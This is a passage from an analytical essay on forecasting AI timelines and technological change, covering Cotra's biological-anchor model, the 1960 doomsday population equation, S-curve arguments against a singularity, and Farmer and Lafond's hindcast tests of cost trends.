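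Yudkowsky also thought the brain was a poor guide to how much computation AI needs. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so some problems that require a lot of computation in a brain should require little on a chip. He was confident that a skilled designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, but did not claim to know how much less.

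A later discovery about language models illustrates his point. In 2022 researchers found that networks need more training data for their size than Cotra had assumed. If AI must be as large as a brain, training it will take more computing power, which moves the forecast date later. But the researchers also found that a smaller network could reach a given level of ability with less computing power, which moves the date earlier. Some readers of Cotra's update argued for the later date and others for the earlier one. Anyone who doesn't assume that AI must be as large as a brain has little reason to accept the later date.

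Karnofsky answers in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can be useful even if the first AI is nothing like a brain. If brute-force training would work at some price, AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford that price, and any better idea would only bring it sooner. This also answers the comparison with watts, because researchers have measured how neural networks improve with more computation, but nobody has a procedure that turns 20 watts into intelligence.

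The bound holds only if adding computing power is enough to produce AI. Yudkowsky suspected that the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond that model's level, even if it were enlarged to the size of a brain. Neural networks have improved enormously since then, so his doubt about the general approach looks much weaker, though nobody has tested the exact design he meant because companies have also changed how they train and use the networks. Even if the bound holds, AI could arrive much earlier, and that possibility matters more to people who fear it will come before anyone is ready.

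Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median was about 30 years away, the interval that Platt had mocked. But in 2022 her median was only 18 years away, so her date had moved closer, whereas Good's had moved further away.

### Faster algorithms and larger training runs

The biggest error in Cotra's forecast was how fast she expected better algorithms to lower the threshold. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment of the forecast, which used data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year. In Epoch's data the gain was 200%, so each year the same amount of computation achieved three times as much as the year before.

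Cotra had admitted that she did very little research on this number. Her main source was a 2020 study of programs that label photographs, which found that the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the best one of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to make progress on a whole mind than on a narrow task with a clear score. But later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the task and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet made the easy improvements.

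Forecasters combine algorithms, hardware and spending into a quantity called effective computation, to which they can apply the threshold formula. Alexander reports that the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who revised her model in 2023, implied growth of 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's figures give 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with 3.0-fold growth in efficiency. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median arrival date of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's figures into it, the date moved to 2030.

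Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The table starts from that figure and shows when training runs would reach four of Cotra's thresholds if growth stayed constant. Cotra did not assume constant growth, so the middle column gives earlier dates than her report would.

| Anchor | Median threshold in 2020 | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
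| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Evolution | More than 10^40 | 2050 or later | 2036 or later |

At Epoch's rate of physical growth, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 6 × 10^26 operations. That is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 operations at 2020 efficiency, well above the lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of the anchor for short tasks. AI has not yet automated most scientific work, so Cotra's lifetime anchor was probably too low.

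The older brain estimates were lower still. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain with Moravec's speed performs about 10^23 operations in that time, fewer than engineers used to train GPT-3. With Kurzweil's figure, a brain performs about 2 × 10^25, which the largest training runs would have reached in about 2023. Training runs of these sizes did not produce a machine with the full range of an adult's abilities, so the methods of those years evidently needed much more computation than a brain performs during childhood.

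The dates in the last column depend on growth rates that may not last. Physical computation has grown so fast partly because companies keep spending more, and they can't multiply their budgets forever. If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates above, effective computation would still grow about four-fold a year, slightly faster than Cotra and Davidson expected with spending growth included. But algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers could no longer afford larger experiments.

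Alexander considers the method largely vindicated, because correcting one or two numbers gives a date, 2030, that people now find plausible. He is right that computing power matters as much as Cotra supposed, and that she and Davidson predicted the growth in spending well. But the agreement on 2030 is weak evidence, since current estimates rely on the same trends as the corrected model, and the method has not yet been tested against AI's actual arrival.

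Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030. Its model allowed for a huge range of thresholds, but Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousand-fold error in the threshold shifts the date by only three years, while the error in the growth rate shifted it by more than a decade.

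## The doomsday equation of 1960: a curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a formula to the history of world population. According to the formula, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curves that Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra used to forecast AI also rise very fast, but they have a finite value at every date.

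The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, as the physicist Victor Yakovenko explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). But the year was a serious result, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

### Fitting two thousand years of population

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This gives a logistic curve, which describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and his colleagues in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois argued that people are different because they can communicate. People can form a "coalition" against nature, and a larger coalition may be more effective. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population.

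They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the three constants that fitted them best:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula nearly equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. In 1960, about 67 years were left, which gives about 2.7 billion people, or 2.8 billion with the exact exponent. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

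The paper claims that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its authors thought they were in a much better position, because they had to extend their data by only 4%. But that extension is short only in calendar years, because the curve doubles about five times in the 1,958 years of data and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

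They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, but astronomers in 1960 thought the universe was 24 billion years old.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

If the exponent is exactly 1, the population grows in proportion to its own square:

dN/dt = N²/C,

where C is the constant 1.79 × 10^11. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. It therefore follows a straight line down to zero, and if it gets there at date t0, then

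1/N = (t0 − t)/C, or N = C/(t0 − t).

This is hyperbolic growth. N doubles whenever the time left halves. (The paper's own formula for the doubling time also gives a half, although the paper prints 0.445.) Starting in 1960, the doublings take about 33, 17, 8 and 4 years, and so on. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into

67 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 67 years.

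By the spring of 2025 the population would have had to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

With exponential growth, whose doubling time stays the same, infinitely many doublings would take forever. But growth need not be proportional to the square to reach infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any extra power of N is enough. If

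dN/dt = r · N^(1+δ)

and δ is above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−δ) times as long as the last. When δ is 0.1, that is 93% as long, and infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first. When δ is 0, the population never becomes infinite. Noisy data can rarely show whether δ is zero or merely small, so a good fit to the past can't show whether a quantity is heading for infinity.

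Hyperbolic growth also changes which errors matter in a forecast. The curve reaches a threshold X at t0 − C/X, so it reaches 100 billion people less than two years before doomsday and a trillion about two months before. Setting a high threshold ten times too low therefore barely changes the predicted date, but any error in t0 shifts every predicted date equally.

### The curve against the real population

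The table compares the formula with the actual population, interpolated between the dates when the population passed each billion. Each actual growth rate is the average between the two dates used for the interpolation.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.1% |
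| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.2% |

For more than thirty years, the world population stayed at or above the curve. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper and the predicted doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% around 1970 and then fallen, while the curve required it to keep rising. Actual growth dropped below the curve's rate in the 1970s, about twenty years before the population dropped below the curve.

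This may be why later papers disagree about when the formula failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says that growth began to diverge from the curve within a few years of the 1960 paper, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says that the divergence became evident in the late 1970s. A forecaster who checked only the size of the population could have trusted the formula for two decades after it stopped describing how the population was growing.

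### What broke the trend

Hyperbolic growth needs a loop in which more people develop more technology, which supports more people. Yakovenko's model has one variable for population and another for knowledge, technology and infrastructure, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other.

Technological progress stopped speeding up population growth because families had fewer children as countries grew richer, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that growth can accelerate in this way only while higher output leads to a larger population. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses the same idea to explain why world output accelerated over 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Data up to 1958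 could not have revealed the change, because world population growth had not yet slowed.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted population growth to stop. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just above two children, possibly through legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Yakovenko cites a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that the world's fertility rate would soon be too low to keep the population constant, if it wasn't already.

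The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The Science News headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), omits this condition. Later events can't refute the conditional claim, because it is arithmetic. But the paper also concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with the population for at least three more generations, and it dates doomsday to within about ten years. It overstated how likely the condition was to hold.

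Yakovenko repeated the fit with data up to 2023 and again found that a hyperbola describes the population well, this time from 1700 to 2000, with infinity in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve. He estimates that growth became about four times as fast around then, and attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. So the mechanism had already changed once during the period covered by the 1960 data, but fitting a single curve to all 24 estimates hid the change. Estimates for early centuries are also very uncertain. For the time of Christ, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, while Johansen and Sornette use about 300 million.

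Fitting the slowdown doesn't tell a forecaster what comes next. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C / √((t0 − t)² + τ²),

where τ, which he estimates at 32 years, keeps the denominator from reaching zero. This produces a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had smoothed the growth rate in a similar way instead of the population, and his curve levels off at a ceiling and never falls. United Nations projections from 2022 have a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's steep fall comes from his choice of a symmetrical formula, since the population has not yet started to shrink. His peak already looks too low. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at about 70 million more people a year it passes 8.23 billion by the end of 2026.

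### Later dates for a singularity

Johansen and Sornette re-examined the question using population data up to 1998, along with world output and stock market indices. They fixed the date of infinity at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and all three gave tolerable fits to the population. According to Yakovenko, the exponents for these dates were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a small change in the exponent offsets a decade's change in the date. When Johansen and Sornette instead estimated the date from the data, they got 2078 for the population and about 2068 for two American stock indices.

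They then added oscillations that become faster as the date approaches, of the form

(t0 − t)^β · cos(ω · ln(t0 − t)),

because physicists had found such patterns in other systems with singularities, such as materials about to break. This gave their main result, 2052 ± 10. The margin shows how precisely the longer formula fixes the date, provided that it is the right formula. It leaves out the doubt about whether to include the oscillations, which moved the date for the population by 26 years.

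They read the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not as a prediction that anything would become infinite. They thought the change might already have begun, because population growth had peaked about 80 years before their date. This reading is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because if the transition can start 80 years early, very little that happens around 2052 could contradict it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) warns that apparent successes can be coincidences. One forecast of a singularity in output per person in 2005 seemed to have predicted the 2008 financial crisis.

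David Roodman, an adviser at Open Philanthropy, dealt with uncertainty more directly in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from about 10,000 BCE onwards. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks push output above or below its expected path, so the model gives a range of possible futures and their probabilities.

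Most of the past figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what Roodman's model would have predicted. In a well-calibrated model only about a fifth would, so his seems to allow for more randomness than the record contains. Even so, in its projections an explosion is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Davidson reports that the model also gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

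Roodman called the near-certainty of an explosion implausible, though he didn't think this justified rejecting the method. If the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that the range of plausible futures is wide. The model also fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly. Its date assumes a feedback from output to population. If Davidson is right, that feedback has largely stopped, though AI able to do people's work could restore it.

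### Modis and the S-curve

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, expects every such trend to turn out to be the early part of a logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − m))).

M is the ceiling, m is the date at which the curve is halfway to it, and α sets the steepness. Long before m, the second term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, which leaves the exponential

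X(t) ≈ M · e^(α(t − m)).

Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1 + e^(α(t − m)). When the logistic has reached a share p of its ceiling, this ratio equals 1/(1 − p), so the exponential exceeds the logistic by p/(1 − p) times the logistic's value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How much higher the exponential is |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

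Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15%, which appears when the ceiling is still about seven times the current level. From this and three historical cases, he infers that the trends Kurzweil relies on can grow at most about 14-fold more. This doesn't follow, because a trend that still looks exponential only shows that the ceiling is at least several times higher than the current level, and it could be a million times higher.

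Forecasters who look for ceilings can also expect growth to stop too soon. Modis wrote in 2012 that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Elsewhere he expected it to level off at 33% within ten years, although he thought it would eventually grow further. By 2023, about 90% of people in the EU and well over half of those in the rest of the world were online.

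One of Modis's best examples shows how a new curve can start on top of an old one. Cumulative US oil production looked exponential until about 1951 and then closely followed a logistic curve, but shale drilling later raised annual production above its 1970 peak. Kurzweil makes the same argument about successive computing paradigms. Modis replies that a larger S-curve encloses each series of small ones and also has a ceiling. He may be right, but a forecaster can't use this without knowing how high the larger ceiling is.

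### Milestones and waves of AI

Modis also applied both curves to the history of the universe. He compiled 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and assumed all were equally important. He measured the complexity each one added by dividing 1 by the number of years until the next. The two curves fitted about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential was too high. They gave very different dates for the next five milestones, listed in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024).

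| Milestone | Logistic date | Exponential date |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis says that none of the five has happened, which counts against the exponential. It would be hard to find five events since 2009 that rank with the discovery of DNA's structure or nuclear energy. But Modis uses his own judgment to decide what qualifies. Someone who counted the chatbots of late 2022 as the 29th milestone would place it about midway between his two dates.

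In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) described the history of AI as a sum of S-shaped (logistic) curves, one for each wave of progress. They fitted it to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The three waves have midpoints in about 1957, 1993 and 2024. If no fundamental breakthrough comes, Jin and colleagues expect the current wave to fade between 2035 and 2040. A count of AI research papers gave similar dates. They conclude that the Singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

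Jin and colleagues' S-curve formula fits much better than a plain exponential. They also tested the kind of oscillating curve that Johansen and Sornette had used, which speeds up towards a critical date. The S-curves did far better for academic systems alone. For all AI systems together, the S-curves got 168.6 and the oscillating curve 168.9 on a standard score that penalizes extra constants, where lower is better. The combined data therefore barely distinguish growth that is about to slow down from growth that is still accelerating.

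The fitted waves are also getting bigger, with ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The second is about four times as large as the first, and the third is about 26 times as large as the second. Three waves are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect the fourth to be small. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the current wave runs out. Their counts of systems and papers are also a poor measure of what AI can do, because the number of new systems could level off while each one became far more capable.

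### Whether anything real can become infinite

In a post for Princeton CITP, Felten writes that he knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The first point is strong, but the second is wrong about human history. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment on the post that population once grew by about 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

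Such growth can stay finite because real changes happen in steps. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* notes that versions of these models that advance in steps have no singularity. If the 1960 rule starts with 2.8 billion people and updates the population every 25 years, roughly a generation, it gives about 11 billion in 2035. The population keeps growing faster, but it is finite after any number of steps.

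*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, argues that even exponential growth in machine intelligence is doubtful, partly because of diminishing returns. If the first generation of machines gains half the starting level of intelligence, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, intelligence never more than doubles. These gains follow the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, as do the doubling times in the doomsday equation. If the gains and the time between generations both shrank this way, the machines would go through infinitely many generations in a finite time and still end up only twice as intelligent.

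Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale would not remove a hyperbolic singularity, because the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) also becomes infinite at t = 1, but a scale with a maximum value would. Von Foerster and colleagues did not have this problem because they were counting people, whereas nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

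Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever. He thought it was more useful to ask whether technology leaves room for the economy to grow 10% or even 100% a year before it reaches its limits, since most people would call that a singularity. An economy growing 100% a year becomes about a thousand times larger in ten years.

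## Fifty-three technologies: testing how well past trends predict costs

In 1957, three years before the doomsday equation appeared, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of human history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument, which begins like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
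2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that "historicism", his name for doctrines that claim to find the laws or trends behind history, must fail.

He defended the second step by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The online magazine Mises Wire explains that people who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that someone in 1957 with a clear idea of how the internet would work would already have made much of the discovery. The argument about Deep Blue has the same form, since anyone who could predict all its moves could play them.

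McDonough's example of such a failure is Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation, which did not allow for later improvements in farming. Karl Marx's forecast of revolution had the further problem that capitalists could read his books and change their behaviour to prevent it.

Popper admitted that his argument does not rule out every social prediction. Economists, for instance, can sometimes say that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough takes Popper's target to be grand predictions that one epoch must give way to another. A forecast of the Singularity looks like one of these, unlike a forecast of the price of computing power.

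### Unknown inventions and a predictable price

The third step of Popper's argument does not follow from the second. A forecaster may be unable to describe any future inventions and still predict their combined effect on a price. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the price of solar panels as an example. In 1956 a panel cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Nobody in 1956 could have listed the improvements that made this possible. But from 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year on average, and a forecaster could have used that rate without knowing how engineers would keep it up.

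It is hard to know whether the rate will last. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890. A sceptic could ask why we shouldn't expect coal to become much cheaper over the next 20 years while solar panels become more expensive.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well past trends predict costs, using records of 62 technologies that each covered between 10 and 39 years. They used hindcasts, which means they chose a date in the past, fitted a formula to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what happened later. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because the later data cannot influence the forecast.

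They compared several formulas for the cost of one unit of a technology. The general version of Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time:

c(t) = c0 · e^(−at).

Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

c = b · x^(−w).

Each doubling of x then lowers the cost by the same percentage. People often explain this as learning by doing. A third formula, from Goddard, uses only the current year's production, on the theory that large factories are cheaper to run per unit.

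Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods. A formula from the economist William Nordhaus, which combines Moore's law with Wright's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. It had enough adjustable constants to fit random variation in the data as well as the trend.

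Forecasting error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The costs of beer and sodium were among the easiest to predict.

By then Kurzweil had limited his law of accelerating returns to information technologies. Nagy and colleagues found that computers and similar products improve unusually fast, but that many other products also improve at a roughly exponential rate.

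### Why Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts

The two laws attribute progress to different things. Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, costs fall because people make more of the product. The engineer Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 why it is hard to tell them apart. If total production grows exponentially, then

x(t) = x0 · e^(gt), so e^t = (x/x0)^(1/g).

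Putting this into Moore's law gives

c = c0 · (x/x0)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law with w = a/g. For transistors, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that a was 0.498 and g was 0.582. These predict a w of 0.856, and the value they measured separately was 0.849.

Lafond and colleagues tested both laws again on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using manufacturers' actual production in the forecast years, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction could easily erase the difference.

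The extra information helps so little because total production grows smoothly even when yearly production does not. One bad year hardly changes the total. If yearly production grows by about 10% on average, the growth rate of total production varies only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production. Forecasting costs from total production is therefore much like forecasting them from the passage of time.

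Other studies disagree about which law is better. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law far better, and a 2016 study by Magee and others that found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

The difference matters if production growth speeds up or slows down. If an investment boom ends and factories stop expanding, a forecaster using Wright's law will expect costs to fall more slowly, while one using Moore's law will expect them to keep falling at the same rate. Cotra expected spending on AI training to stop growing so fast eventually. The records Nagy and colleagues collected contain too few slowdowns in production growth to show which forecaster would be right.

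### A trend with accumulating shocks

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large the error in a forecast should be. They described cost as a random walk with drift. Write y for the natural logarithm of the cost. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average change each year, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. The shock n is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. A shock could be a shortage of materials or an unusually good invention.

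In this model, shocks last, so if a shortage raises this year's price, next year's price starts from the higher level. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the logarithms of past prices assumes instead that the price will return to the line. Nagy and colleagues used this method to forecast solar panel prices. Panels had recently become more expensive than their trend line implied, so the forecast began with a sharp drop in the first year.

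To forecast with the random walk, take the average yearly change over the last m years and continue it from the latest price. After τ years the forecast will be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will have accumulated, and the average of m past changes will not equal the true drift. Together they give an expected squared error of

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from the new shocks. Each year adds K² to the expected squared error, so τ years add τK². Because some shocks cancel others, the error itself grows only with the square root of time.

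The second term, τ²/m, comes from the estimate of the drift. An average of m changes has a squared error of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its square τ² times as large. More past data make this term smaller. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, a wrong growth rate is expected to add more error than new shocks.

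Farmer and Lafond also had to combine technologies with very different amounts of noise. They divided each error by the forecaster's own estimate of K, which also comes from the last m changes. The expected squared error on this scale is

((m − 1)/(m − 3)) · (τ + τ²/m).

The factor at the front allows for error in the estimate of K. A few years of unusually small cost changes can make a technology look steadier than it is, which makes later forecast errors look very large by comparison. The factor is 2 when m is 5, but only 1.06 when m is 37.

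### Transistors over 20 years

Farmer and Lafond's record for the cost of a transistor covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50 and K is 0.24. At that drift, the logarithm of the cost should fall by 10 over 20 years, which is a fall in cost by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

With all 37 changes, the formula gives

1.06 · (20 + 400/37) ≈ 32.6.

The square root is 5.7, and multiplying it by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.37 in the logarithm, or about a factor of 4 in cost. Since the logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, this error equals 2.7 years of progress. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the cost by a factor of 4 and still predict to within three years when the cost will reach a given level.

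With only the last five changes, the formula gives 2 · (20 + 400/5) = 200. The typical error rises to a factor of 30 in cost, or about seven years in the date.

These figures were calculated as if each year's shock were independent of the one before. In the data, years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another, and so do slow years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a share of each year's shock, θ, carry over into the next. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors in their hindcasts. With this carryover, shocks cancel less often, so the errors are larger.

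| Yearly changes used | Error in cost, independent shocks | Error in date | Error in cost, correlated shocks | Error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4-fold | 2.7 years | 6-fold | 3.7 years |
| 5 | 30-fold | 7 years | 85-fold | 9 years |

The last two figures in the bottom row are rough, because the formula for correlated shocks is less accurate when m is small. The errors in the table are typical, so a forecaster should expect larger ones in a substantial minority of cases.

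### 6,391 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Because many of the records were short, they based each forecast on only five yearly changes. They looked up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts they could check.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts. They were smaller when the researchers used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in the main analysis. If growth rates had often changed, using more old data could have made the forecasts worse.

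The formula's match to the size of the errors is less impressive than its match to how they grew. With independent shocks, it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, so Farmer and Lafond chose the value of θ that closed this gap. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, they got only about 0.25. Something else, such as changes in the drift itself, may have added to the errors, but the records are too short to be sure.

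The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a long record produces many overlapping forecasts. The 79-year record for American milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern.

Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, this bias could easily have been chance. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that the bias was real, but it came from fewer technologies. Someone extrapolating past trends should therefore expect their forecasts to be slightly early more often than slightly late.

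### Faster technologies are less predictable in cost

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across the 53, a straight line fits the relation well:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 · (yearly fall in the logarithm of cost).

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that developers of fast-moving technologies may accept more risk in return for larger gains, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

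The relation seems to make computing power harder to forecast, but it matters less for forecasting dates. Dividing K by the yearly fall expresses a typical shock in years of progress.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical shock to cost | The same shock in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.3-fold | 1.0 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.4-fold | 0.6 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.3-fold | 0.5 |
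| Memory chips | 36% | 1.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 1.2-fold | 1.5 |
| Aluminium (the longer of two records) | 2% | 1.1-fold | about 4 |

A bad year affects the cost of memory chips much more than the cost of aluminium, but chip engineers make up the loss in less than a year. Forecasts of when a technology will reach a given cost may therefore be more accurate for a volatile technology that improves quickly than for a stable one that hardly improves.

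### The technologies that are missing

Researchers can only test a method on technologies for which somebody kept records, and a technology that nobody has managed to sell, such as fusion power, has no price to record. Farmer and Lafond collected whatever cost data they could find in published work, and much of their sample is chemicals from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. People are more likely to publish a cost curve for a product that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn that it probably has "a strong sample bias".

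Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis many times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the results barely changed. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual products produced the pattern. It does not correct the bias in the sample, because the random halves are biased too.

They had also dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster would not have had partway through. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that turn out to improve, but not how often a promising technology stops improving.

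The omission may hurt the method less than it seems. A flat price can be easy to forecast, and the random walk allows for a drift of zero or even a rising cost. Nuclear power became more expensive, and forecasters who extrapolated from past costs would at least have had reason to expect this. Experts who didn't extrapolate made forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

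The missing technologies matter most when a Singularity forecast depends on an invention that does not yet exist. Computer chips have a long record of improvement, so the hindcasts are relevant to their cost, but they are not evidence that an unproven method of building a mind will work. Whether such a method will work is the kind of future knowledge that Popper had in mind.

### Breaks in the trend

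Trends sometimes break. The cost of building coal power plants fell for decades, then began to rise in about 1980. Farmer and Lafond left several clear breaks in their data, so their measured errors include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Sceptics are right that any trend might break tomorrow, but the hindcasts give some idea of the usual size of that risk. They can't show how large a break unlike any in the records would be. Like Vinge's hardware curve, the records also come from a time when people did most of the inventing, so they are a poor guide to costs after machines take over that work.

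Very long forecasts go beyond the evidence even without such a break. The main tests stop at 20 years. Nagy and colleagues also cite research showing that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they infer that a constant rate of improvement is a reasonable approximation only over shorter periods.

### A cheaper transistor and a more capable machine

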